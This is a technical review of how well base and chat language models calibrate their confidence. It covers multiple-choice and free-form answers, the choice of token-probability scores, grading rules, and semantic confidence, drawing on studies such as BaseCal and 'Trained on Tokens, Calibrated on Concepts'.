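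A chat template can indicate who gave an answer, which Kadavath and colleagues' prompts could not. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this to test whether chat models assign a higher P(True) to an answer presented as their own. On average, P(True) was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn than when it was in the user's turn. The difference ranged from 7 points for Qwen3 30B to 31 for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, the one commercial model they tested, it was 7.6 points.

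They call this an "ownership bias" and contrast it with sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the user. If sycophancy were the stronger influence, the models would have given higher confidence to answers in the user's turn.

In this experiment, the researchers placed every option in the assistant's turn, including the three wrong ones, as if the model had chosen it. Some additional confidence would be reasonable if the model had chosen the answer, because the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B picks the right letter on 79% of MMLU questions, while an arbitrary option is right 25% of the time. The prompt might therefore mislead even a model with sound judgment into overconfidence.

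That is unlikely to explain the whole effect. On GSM8K math word problems, where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe the answers as self-generated, P(True) was still 19.5 points higher on average in the assistant's turn, and ECE was 14.2 points higher. They also found the effect on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without options. The effect was larger on MMLU when models stated their confidence as a percentage (18.1 points) or in words such as "high" (26.8 points). But in those two tests the prompt also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the turn may not explain all of the difference.

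As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose letting the model answer, then putting its answer in the user's turn of a new prompt and asking how likely that answer is to be correct. This takes a second request but no training or access to the model's parameters. In the MMLU test, it reduced the chat models' average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190, closing about half the gap to the base models' 0.096.

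The benefit of putting the answer in the user's turn depends heavily on the model. Only the two Llama models matched or beat their base versions, while Qwen3 4B's ECE hardly changed and Gemma 3 4B's was still 0.403. The four options' probabilities should add up to 100%, but they still added up to at least 135% on average. Lower confidence also didn't guarantee better judgment. Only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B had Brier scores below 0.1875, the score for answering 25% every time, so the other four chat models would have done better with that constant answer.

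## Short free-form answers: which number is the confidence

For a multiple-choice question, the obvious measure of confidence is the probability of a single token, the answer's letter. When a model answers in its own words, a tester can choose among several measures, and the choice can change ECE by more than chat tuning does.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France replies "Paris" with probability 0.45, "It's Paris" with probability 0.20 and "The capital of France is Paris" with probability 0.10. The most likely string has a probability of 0.45, but all three replies mean Paris, and their probabilities add up to 0.75. If the model is right on 75% of questions like this one, its confidence in the meaning is calibrated. But a tester who takes the probability of the most likely string as the confidence will find the model underconfident by 0.30.

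Next-token training doesn't remove this discrepancy, because it rewards accurate probabilities for each wording. If 45% of comparable documents continue with the bare name, 0.45 is the correct probability for that string. A base model can therefore be well calibrated about which words come next but look underconfident about the answer.

### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They studied accuracy rather than calibration. They gave models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families multiple-choice questions without listing the options in the prompt, then took as the answer the option whose full text had the highest probability after the question.

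In one question, a person wants to submerge himself in water and needs to know what to use. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model that correctly favors a bath will put much of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option. The wrong option "puddle" can then get a higher probability than "whirlpool bath". In another example, GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it ranks "Canada" first if the right answer is written as "U.S. of A."

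Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral text, while "puddle" has 0.003 and 0.0003. The ratios are 100 and 10, so "whirlpool bath" is chosen despite its lower probability after the question. For the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on the everyday reasoning test CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, but lowered it from 57.6% to 53.5% on HellaSwag. The correction doesn't help with calibration, because the ratios aren't probabilities, so a tester can't compare them with the share of right answers.

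Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much probability the competing strings could be taking. Let ℓ be a listed answer, G<sub>ℓ</sub> the set of all strings that mean the same as ℓ, and x the prompt. The probability lost to other wordings is

$$\sum_{\ell}\bigl(P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x)\bigr) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\ell} P(\ell \mid x)$$

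The left side is hard to compute because nobody can list every synonym, but the right side requires only the probabilities of the listed answers. If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, at most 0.10 remains for unlisted wordings. Even if all of that belonged to "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, so other wordings can't have changed the model's choice.

Measuring calibration requires a stricter condition than measuring accuracy. In the same example, the model's confidence in the meaning "whirlpool bath" could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, so differences in wording could make the model look underconfident by up to 0.10, even though its choice of answer would not change. In the Paris example, if "Lyon" is the only other listed answer and has probability 0.05, half the probability is unaccounted for, and the confidence in Paris could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95.

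Wiegreffe and colleagues found that showing the options, together with one or more solved examples, moves most of the probability onto the listed strings. With two examples, other wordings could have changed an instruction-tuned model's choice on at most 5% of questions. Accuracy didn't always improve, and it fell substantially for two base models, OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 called curie, when the prompt included the options. Showing the options also turns the task back into multiple choice, so a tester who wants a free-form answer needs another way to handle alternative wordings.

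### Multiplying or averaging the tokens

For a reply of T tokens, the whole-string probability and the average token probability are

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Some papers use the geometric mean instead of the ordinary average. For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.40 to the one token that names a city and 0.99 to every other token.

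| Reply | Whole string | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city's name alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The name and five other tokens | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| The name and ten other tokens | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The model gives the city the same probability in all three cases. The product stays close to 0.40, but both averages rise as the sentence gets longer because the added tokens are easy to predict. A model that usually answers in full sentences will therefore look more confident by either average than one that gives only names, even if both are equally uncertain of the answer.

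The average can hide real doubt about the answer, while the product has the opposite weakness of counting all doubt about wording as doubt about the answer. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.95, but before reaching it has two equally likely ways to begin the sentence and then two equally likely ways to continue. The three token probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.95, so their product is 0.24 and their average is 0.65. The product is low mostly because the phrasing was uncertain.

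A tester can avoid both weaknesses by sampling replies and counting how many share a meaning, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* does with 50 replies per question. This takes far more computation, and many studies of short answers still use a token average.

### Base models scoring chat models' answers

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked in *BaseCal* whether the good calibration of base models on lettered questions extends to short answers. They tested chat models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 families on four sets of short-answer questions and on MMLU. They gave the models five solved examples and asked for a brief answer, or for a single letter on MMLU. Confidence was the average token probability, which on MMLU is the letter probability if the reply is a single token.

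They then gave the question and the chat model's reply to the corresponding base model, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to the same tokens. The table shows the ECE of both scores, labeled "own" where the chat model scored its own reply and "base" where the base model scored it.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, own | Base | Qwen2.5 7B, own | Base | OLMo 2 7B, own | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
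| MMLU (lettered) | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.257 | 0.039 | 0.247 | 0.047 |
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.212 | 0.027 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.449 | 0.198 | 0.364 | 0.159 |
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.556 | 0.316 | 0.440 | 0.230 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.601 | 0.322 | 0.446 | 0.213 |

The chat models are mostly worse calibrated on short answers than on multiple-choice letters, but their calibration also varies greatly across the four short-answer sets. Llama's ECE rises by 0.07 from MMLU to TriviaQA and by another 0.28 from TriviaQA to NQ, even though both of those use short answers. OLMo 2 is slightly better calibrated on TriviaQA than on MMLU. Something other than the format must be causing much of the variation.

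Accuracy is the obvious candidate. If a model is never underconfident, its ECE cannot exceed 1 minus its accuracy. Under that assumption, a model with an ECE of 0.453 on NQ answered at most 55% of the questions correctly, and Qwen2.5, with an ECE of 0.601 on SQuAD, answered at most 40% correctly. SQuAD is a reading test whose questions refer to a passage, but Tan and colleagues' prompt contains only the question. The models had to answer from memory, which must have made many of the questions harder or even ambiguous.

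#### What the base model's score measures

With the base model's score, ECE was lower in all 15 cases, and for Llama and OLMo 2 it was slightly lower on TriviaQA than on MMLU. Tan and colleagues conclude that base models remain better calibrated in free-form answering. But in this table the base model rates the chat model's answers instead of answering the questions itself. The paper's charts for TriviaQA do compare base and chat models, but they don't show whose answers the base models scored.

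The distinction matters because a model usually gives high probabilities to the answers it generated. Greedy decoding takes the model's most likely token at each step, including any token whose probability the model overestimates. It doesn't use a second model's probabilities, so the second model's average will tend to be lower. Kim and Kang observed something similar with two prompts to one model. When the prompts led to different answers, the answer from one prompt scored 0.318 higher than the other answer under its own prompt, but 0.121 lower under a prompt close to the one that produced the other answer.

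A lower score reduces the ECE of an overconfident model whether or not it reflects better judgment. One way to check for better judgment is to compare the base model's score with a chat score that has simply been rescaled. Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature to the chat models' scores, using questions with known answers. For Llama, this gave about the same ECE as the base model's score, so the Brier score mainly shows how well each one separates right answers from wrong ones:

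| Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, fitted temperature | ECE, base model's score | Brier, fitted temperature | Brier, base model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.202 | 0.147 |
| TriviaQA | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.170 | 0.172 |

On MMLU the base model's probabilities were clearly more informative, but on TriviaQA they were no better than the rescaled chat score. The base model's main contribution on TriviaQA therefore seems to have been a more suitable level of confidence, which is still useful because it required no labelled answers. A fitted temperature also depends on the model's accuracy on the questions used to fit it. When Tan and colleagues applied temperatures fitted on one short-answer set to another, average ECE rose by 0.089.

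They also got nearly the same result with less computation by training a linear map to predict the base model's internal state from the chat model's state just before it produces a token. The base model's final layer then converts the predicted state into probabilities. Across the 15 cases, average ECE was 0.370 for the chat models' own scores, 0.186 with this map and 0.164 with the full base model. This suggests that chat tuning preserves much of the information underlying the base model's confidence.

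#### Size, training stage and other scores

Larger models were better calibrated. On TriviaQA, the ECE of Qwen2.5's chat versions fell from 0.341 at 7 billion parameters to 0.209 at 72 billion, and the ECE of the base models' scores fell from 0.112 to 0.044.

OLMo 2's developers published the model at each stage of its training. Its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, so most of the overconfidence was already present after SFT. The SFT version of Mistral that He and colleagues tested kept its calibration on lettered questions, but the two results differ in model and SFT data as well as format.

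The way Tan and colleagues obtained the confidence also affected how well calibrated the same answers looked. For Llama's answers on NQ, ECE was 0.453 using the average token probability, 0.444 using P(True) and 0.269 using the confidence the model stated when asked. On TriviaQA, the corresponding values were 0.173, 0.248 and 0.177. OLMo 2's stated confidence on NQ had an ECE of 0.203, which made it better calibrated than the base model's score.

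### Tuning does not always make the scores worse

The effect of chat tuning is less uniform in other free-form tests. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared how eight base models and their instruction-tuned versions labeled 500 requests with the user's intent. The models wrote each label as text, and the confidence came from the probabilities of the generated tokens. ECE was higher after tuning in five pairs and lower in three. It fell from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5 3B and roughly halved from 0.173 for Qwen2.5 7B, whose chat version was badly overconfident in *BaseCal*.

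A label is an unusual free-form answer because it comes from a fixed set and has one accepted wording. Without examples, a base model may spread its probability over many strings instead of favoring that wording. Instruction tuning could improve calibration just by training the model to give the label as requested. The study doesn't test this explanation, but similar uncertainty about format makes base models look underconfident on zero-shot lettered questions.

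*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) studied SFT on a specific task instead of general chat tuning. It covered translation, question answering and mathematics, with six models and twelve confidence scores. After SFT, the scores became less reliable in 112 of the 216 combinations (43 statistically significant) and more reliable in 104 (47 statistically significant).

The paper measures how well confidence scores rank answers by quality, although it calls this calibration. It discards the least confident answers first and tracks how much the average quality of the rest improves. Scores can rank answers well and still be far too high, so the result doesn't contradict the rise in ECE that Tan and colleagues found.

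After SFT, scores based on token probabilities tended to become overconfident relative to the quality of the answers, while scores based on agreement between several outputs tended to become underconfident. Similarity to the training data also affected the scores, apart from any effect on quality, so a fine-tuned model may give a high probability to an answer because it resembles the examples it was trained on.

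With enough scores to choose from, most models can look calibrated on some question set. In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), every model had an ECE of about 0.1 or less on one open-ended set for at least one score, although many scores deteriorated significantly after instruction tuning. This is limited evidence of calibration, because a tester who computes many scores and reports the best will sometimes find one whose average is close to the model's accuracy by chance, and the match may not hold on other questions.

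### Three causes of a gap between formats

When ECE is higher for short answers than for letters, the cause may be lower accuracy, a different confidence score or a different grader. Suppose a model is given four options per question, assigns its chosen letter a probability of 0.75 every time and gets 70% right, so its ECE is 0.05. If it got 50% right without the options and its confidence stayed at 0.75, its ECE would rise to 0.25 from the loss of accuracy alone.

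But there is no longer a letter probability to use as the confidence, so the tester needs a new score and a rule for deciding which answers are right. Suppose 50% of the answers are right under a lenient rule and 40% under one that requires the exact wording of the reference answer. For simplicity, assume each candidate score has the same value on every question.

| Confidence score | Value | ECE, lenient grading | ECE, exact wording |
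|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability of the meaning | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Whole-string probability | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average token probability | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

The same answers have an ECE between 0.05 and 0.45, depending on which number is used as the confidence. The model's confidence in the meaning of its answer is as well calibrated as the probability it gave to the option letter, but someone who used the average token probability might conclude that calibration gets much worse without answer options.

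In *BaseCal*, MMLU and the short-answer sets differ in all three possible causes and in the questions themselves. Studies that use the same questions with and without options show the effect of answer format more clearly.

#### Accuracy

Chhikara kept the questions and the kind of confidence fixed. All nine models were tuned and stated their confidence, so the results don't depend on token probabilities. On SimpleQA, most of the improvement in ECE when the models were given answer options seems to have come from higher accuracy.

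Making questions easier by adding answer options doesn't always improve calibration. On TriviaQA, it increased ECE for GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. If accuracy rose while stated confidence stayed the same, an overconfident model's ECE should have fallen. So if accuracy did rise, either stated confidence rose by more, or accuracy overtook it and left the models underconfident. Chhikara also found that options reduced overconfidence more on ambiguous questions than on those where models already recalled the answer with high confidence.

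This experiment has no base models, so it can't show what chat tuning does. It also doesn't show whether the options would have affected token probabilities in the same way.

#### The confidence score

Kim and Kang isolated the effect of the score by keeping the answers fixed as well. They tested five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ (school science), TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, for 20 combinations of model and dataset. Each model gave a short guess and stated a probability that it was right. Kim and Kang then computed the geometric mean of the same guess's token probabilities after different prompts.

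This mean was much lower after a bare question than after the prompt that had produced the guess, but average ECE was almost the same, at 0.309 and 0.308 respectively. The score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. ECE changed by 0.287 in a typical combination, but the increases and decreases cancelled out in the average.

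Which prompt gave the lower ECE depended on how hard the questions were. The original prompt did better than the bare question in eight of the ten combinations with accuracy above 50%, but in none with accuracy below 50%, because there its high scores were further from accuracy than the bare question's low scores.

The original prompt did produce better rankings. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one was 0.757 with it, compared with 0.568 after the bare question. Adding the same amount to every score would not change the ranking, so the prompt must have changed some answers' scores more than others.

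Most of the change came from an instruction to reply with only a guess, as short as possible. When Kim and Kang added it, this alone raised the average score from 0.185 to 0.562 and the ranking measure from 0.549 to 0.722. Asking for a probability as well barely affected the ranking. The instruction probably helps because a chat model would otherwise answer in a sentence, which makes a bare name an improbable opening even when the model could answer correctly. How improbable varies with the question, which adds noise unrelated to correctness.

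Kim and Kang repeated the test on SciQ and MMLU with lettered options. Asking for a probability as well as a letter, instead of the letter alone, changed ECE by 0.071 on average, and by only 0.027 without Qwen3.5 9B, the one model that remained very sensitive to the prompt. Clear instructions may account for much of the stability that the lettered format seems to provide, because the letter-only prompt already included an instruction to give nothing except the answer. The corresponding change among the free-form prompts, from the instruction to give only a short guess to the full prompt, was 0.113.

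In base models, changing the prompt changed ECE by 0.140, about half as much. This comparison is weak because base models often didn't follow the requested format, and Kim and Kang had to drop those replies. They kept more than 90% of the questions for the two Qwen base models but only 12% to 37% for the other three. The remaining questions may be unusual, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well calibrated base models are on short answers.

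Asking for a stated confidence doesn't fully avoid the string problem either. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and Kim and Kang asked the chat models how likely a supplied answer was to be right. Where the dataset's main form differed from the first alternative on its list, the models gave the main form 0.152 more confidence than the alternative, although both were correct. On average, the models were slightly less confident in the first alternative than in another model's wrong answer to the same question.

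#### The grader

A letter is right or wrong, but a short answer needs a rule that decides which wordings to accept. Kim and Kang used a lenient rule that ignores capitals and punctuation and accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. They compared this with an exact match. Tan and colleagues had another language model judge whether the reply fully and correctly stated the reference answer. Take a question about who proposed the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953, with the reference answer "Watson and Crick":

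| Reply | Exact match | Containment | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick | right | right | right |
| It was Watson and Crick | wrong | right | right |
| Crick and Watson | wrong | wrong | right |
| Watson | wrong | right | wrong |

The last column follows the instructions Tan and colleagues gave their judge, which were to ignore word order but require all the important information. So containment is more lenient than the judge on incomplete answers and stricter on reordered ones.

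In Kim and Kang's test, exact matching lowered average accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7%. These averages exclude TruthfulQA, where exact matching would have accepted fewer than 5% of the answers. The effect on ECE depends on whether the confidence score is above or below accuracy. Suppose every answer gets a confidence score of 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which are roughly the averages they measured. If a stricter grading rule lowers accuracy from 0.49 to 0.39, the ECE of the low score falls from 0.34 to 0.24 and the ECE of the high score rises from 0.24 to 0.34, so changing only the grading rule reverses which score looks better calibrated.

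The grading rule can also change the outcome of comparisons between token scores and stated confidence. With the bare question as the prompt, exact matching shifted the difference between their ECEs by 0.181 on average, in favour of the token score. With the original prompt, both kinds of confidence were too high and exact matching raised both ECEs by a similar amount, so the difference shifted by only 0.005.

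A judge that understands meaning avoids many of these errors but makes others. For this reason, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tests only multiple-choice and arithmetic questions. It argues that if a human or model graded open answers, a tester couldn't separate the tested model's miscalibration from noise in the grading.

However, a tester who knows how often the judge is wrong can calculate the most its errors could change ECE. Changing the label of one answer out of N changes the accuracy in its bin and moves ECE by at most 1/N, so a judge that mislabels 1% of answers can change ECE by at most 0.01. Tan and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions by hand and disagreed with one. A sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%, but even that rate would change ECE by at most 0.05, much less than the difference of 0.28 between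 Llama's ECE on TriviaQA and on NQ.

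## When calibration carries over to the meaning of an answer

Token scores for short answers depend on wording, so a model can look badly calibrated even when it divides its probability sensibly among the possible answers. Semantic confidence removes this problem by adding up the probabilities of all replies that mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, reports that base models are well calibrated by this measure on open-ended questions, provided they answer without reasoning first. It also proposes how next-token training could produce this result.

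### Grouping replies by meaning

The measure needs a rule for deciding which replies give the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues call this rule a collapsing function, B. It takes a prompt x and a reply z, and returns one of K classes, such as "Paris". The model's probability for class k is the total probability of every reply that B puts in that class:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

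The class with the largest of these probabilities counts as the model's answer, and that probability is the semantic confidence. Calibration here means that semantic confidence matches how often the answer is right.

Nobody can list every possible reply, so testers estimate the probabilities by sampling. Suppose a model answers the question "Who painted *The Night Watch*?" 50 times:

| Reply | Times sampled | Class |
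|---|---|---|
| Rembrandt | 17 | Rembrandt |
| Rembrandt van Rijn | 11 | Rembrandt |
| Rembrandt painted it. | 8 | Rembrandt |
| Vermeer | 9 | Vermeer |
| Frans Hals | 5 | Frans Hals |

The semantic confidence in Rembrandt is 36/50 = 0.72, although the most frequent string makes up only 0.34 of the samples. With 50 samples, the 0.72 estimate has a standard error of about 0.06. It applies to the model's most frequent answer, so a user who asks once has about a 28% chance of getting a different name.

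To group replies, Nakkiran and colleagues first reduced each one to a short answer, using simple text rules for brief replies and another language model, Qwen3 14B, for full sentences. For factual questions, the same model then judged whether two short answers agreed, which put "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" in the same class. Mathematical answers did not need this step because a program can compare numbers directly. The measure matches one in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), so the main new contributions from Nakkiran and colleagues are the theory and the scale of the tests.

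### Why next-token training could calibrate meanings

Suppose a base model has a semantic confidence of 0.70 on a group of questions, but its leading answer is right on only 60% of them. There is a simple correction. Multiply the probability of every reply in the leading class by the same factor w, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. This changes the model's confidence in the answer, but not how it words each answer. If c is the old confidence and a the accuracy, the average training loss changes by

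$$\Delta L(w) = -a \ln w + \ln(1 - c + c\,w)$$

The loss is lowest when the new confidence equals the accuracy. Here that is at w = 0.64, which lowers confidence from 0.70 to 0.60 and reduces the loss by 0.023 per question. At w = 1, which leaves confidence unchanged, the slope of the expression is c − a. So if confidence already equals accuracy, no factor can lower the loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove this for any collapsing function. A model is perfectly calibrated on its leading answers exactly when no reweighting of this kind, even one that uses a different factor at each level of confidence, lowers the loss. They also prove an approximate version: if reweighting can lower the loss only slightly, the calibration error is small. In the simple case above, reweighting can always lower the loss by at least 2(c − a)². A gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy therefore allows a reduction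 of at least 0.02 per question, while a gap of 0.01 may allow only 0.0002.

Nakkiran and colleagues next assume that pretraining has already achieved any reduction in loss that the model could easily learn. This requires only that no simple correction would improve the model, not that it be the best possible one. They cite a theorem by Błasiok and colleagues (2024) as partial support. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, then none of those corrections would improve the network with the lowest training loss in a slightly larger class. But this assumption is probably the part of the argument most open to doubt, because pretraining may not find that network. Question-and-answer text is also presumably a small part of the training data, so a reduction of 0.02 per answer would have little effect on the total loss.

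The assumption helps explain why other neural networks can be badly calibrated. Developers of image classifiers often continue training while the error rate falls, even after the loss on new images has begun to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss and usually stop before it rises. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, this difference is why some image classifiers are severely overconfident while the base language models they tested were not.

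#### Reweighting answers one token at a time

The correction applies to whole replies, but a language model chooses one token at a time. To make "Rembrandt" less likely as its final answer, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token onwards. Let g(t) be the chance that the reply will end up in the leading class if the next token is t. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the corrected probability is

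$$p_{\text{new}}(t) \;\propto\; p(t)\,\bigl[1 + (w-1)\,g(t)\bigr]$$

For example, a model with a confidence of 0.70 in Rembrandt might begin its reply in one of three ways. The table applies the correction with w = 0.64:

| First token | Original probability | Chance of ending at Rembrandt, g | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rembrandt | 0.42 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| Vermeer | 0.18 | 0.0 | 0.24 |
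| It | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.40 |

The probability of "It" stays the same because the word gives no information about which painter will follow. If the reply begins with "It", the model makes the remaining correction when it reaches the name. The total probability of Rembrandt is then 0.60.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit added to the model could do this calculation if it had access to g, but not that training would find such a circuit or that g is easy to learn. Their working claim is that a base model will be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over the classes, even if it doesn't know which answer is right.

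A multiple-choice question answered with a letter is the simplest case. The whole reply is one token, so g is 1 for the leading letter and 0 for the others. The next-token distribution is already the distribution over answers, so the model doesn't have to predict anything about later text, and the correction only has to change one set of probabilities. If the account is correct, base models are well calibrated on letters through the same mechanism that makes them calibrated on names and phrases, but the conditions for it are much easier to meet with letters.

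The account covers only a model's confidence in its top answer. To calibrate the probabilities of all the answers together, the model would have to learn a separate correction for every possible pattern of probabilities, and there are far too many patterns for that. A base model could therefore be calibrated on its top answer but miscalibrated on its second and third choices.

### Results for base and chat models

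Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2. Each test used up to 10,000 questions and 50 samples per question at temperature 1.

Every prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles. "Concise" examples gave a word, phrase or number. "Sentence" examples gave a complete sentence, and the researchers varied the wording between examples. "Chain-of-thought" examples, used only in the mathematical tests, gave reasoning and then an answer. The researchers measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that averages over neighbouring confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins.

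Nearly all the base models were well calibrated in the concise and sentence styles. Answers in the sentence style varied much more in wording, which should have harmed calibration if it depended on particular strings.

SimpleQA is a demanding test of calibration because its questions were chosen to be hard for some of OpenAI's chat models. This selection lowers accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence, so it should make similar models look overconfident. The base models were still reliably calibrated on it.

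Size made little difference to calibration among base models that answered directly. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with less than a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger base models were better calibrated on lettered questions. This difference may be because lettered questions also require the model to match each letter to its option, which small models may do badly, but neither study tests this.

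The result for small models is also less impressive than it sounds. A model that is rarely right can have almost no calibration error if its answers vary so much that its confidence is always very low.

Chat models were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.017 to 0.031 in the two direct styles, while the chat versions had errors of about 0.10 to 0.95 across the three styles. An error of 0.95 is suspiciously high, because it requires almost all the samples to agree and an accuracy of around 5% or less. The most extreme values may reflect a formatting problem, since the text rules could have extracted the same fragment from every reply instead of the model's answer.

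Some chat models were underconfident. Among the overconfident ones, calibration error showed little relation to accuracy beyond the limit that accuracy sets for a model with complete confidence. The account gives no reason to expect chat models to be calibrated, because preference optimisation no longer minimises the loss the argument depends on, but it doesn't predict how they will behave.

### Chain of thought and the weak plurality

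Base models lost their calibration when they reasoned before answering math problems. The calibration error of the three Qwen3 base models above rose to between 0.20 and 0.23 on OpenMathInstruct-2. Surprisingly, the base models were underconfident.

Suppose a base model works through a word problem 50 times. It answers 42 in 30 of the samples, and the other 20 contain a dozen different wrong numbers, so its semantic confidence in 42 is 0.60. Arithmetic mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, so the most frequent answer can be right on almost every problem even when it makes up little more than half the samples. If confidence stays near 0.60 throughout the test while accuracy is close to 100%, the calibration error is about 0.40. Nakkiran and colleagues report this pattern on GSM8K, where the leading answer was almost always right but had only a weak plurality.

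The 0.60 is still the right number for someone who asks the model once, because a single reply reaches 42 only 60% of the time. It looks too low because the test compares it with the accuracy of a vote among 50 replies.

Raising the probability of the leading answer from 0.60 to 1 would reduce the loss by 0.51 per problem, more than 20 times the reduction in the earlier example. The reweighting formula suggests why pretraining doesn't capture this reduction. At the start of the reply, every sensible opening has about the same chance of leading to 42, so changing the first few tokens has little effect. The model would have to make the correction at the steps where its reasoning goes wrong. To do that, it would have to recognise which continuations lead away from 42, and a model that could do this would already make fewer mistakes.

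Reasoning lets a model reach answers it could not have produced immediately, so the model can't predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone. The same base models were calibrated on the same math problems when they answered immediately, so the mathematics itself isn't the obstacle.

With chain of thought, the chat models were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder problems in OpenMathInstruct-2. A weak plurality among a model's sampled answers can explain underconfidence only if the most common answer is usually right. On harder problems, a model may repeat the same mistake in most of its attempts, so its answers agree more often than they are correct.

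### Which training stage changes semantic confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues also compared the base model Mistral 7B with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the account, because SFT uses the same loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness.

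The tuned versions belong to the Zephyr series, in which He and colleagues had already found that DPO, but not SFT, raised confidence on lettered questions. The two studies agree, which suggests that DPO's effect in this series doesn't depend on the answer format. But because both studies used the same series, they aren't independent evidence about other models.

Other model series show that SFT can also cause overconfidence. In OLMo 2, the average token probability was already too high after SFT, and in the Alpaca-Farm models, SFT raised confidence on answer letters. These results are compatible with the account, because training on a set of examples should calibrate a model only on questions like those examples. But they mean the right kind of loss isn't enough to keep a model calibrated on general questions.

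### Predicting calibration without the correct answers

One way to test the working claim is to try to forecast a model's calibration error without knowing any correct answers. This should be possible if calibration depends on whether the model can predict its own distribution of answers.

To try this, Nakkiran and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. They sampled 50 replies to each GSM8K question, reduced each one to its final answer, and trained the added parameters to produce those answers directly from the question. In the chain-of-thought case, the adapted model had to give the final answer without writing the reasoning. They then measured how far its distribution q was from the original model's distribution of answers π, using questions they had kept out of the training:

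$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln q(B_x(z) \mid x)\bigr] - H(\pi_x)$$

The first term is the adapted model's average loss on the original model's answers. H is the entropy of those answers, which is the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. A gap of zero means the adapted model predicts the distribution perfectly.

They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in all three styles. Models with a small gap also had a small calibration error. The large gaps and large errors came from the chain-of-thought tests and from the smallest model when it answered in sentences.

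The test supports the account, but it has only 15 data points from one model family and one dataset. Five of those points involve chain of thought, so much of the correlation may only reflect the finding that reasoning harms calibration. The smallest model's sentence answers are more informative because the model had trouble predicting them and was also miscalibrated, even though it hadn't reasoned first. More cases like this would make the evidence much stronger.

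### What the result depends on

All the base-model tests used five solved examples from the same dataset, so they don't show how well calibrated base models are without examples, when uncertainty about format could return. If 20 of 50 replies continue the prompt with something other than an answer, and 22 of the remaining 30 name Rembrandt, the confidence in Rembrandt is 22/50 = 0.44 instead of 22/30 = 0.73. The grouping procedure doesn't correct this. For sentence replies, the grouping model is instructed to return a reply unchanged if it doesn't address the question, so such replies tend to form their own classes.

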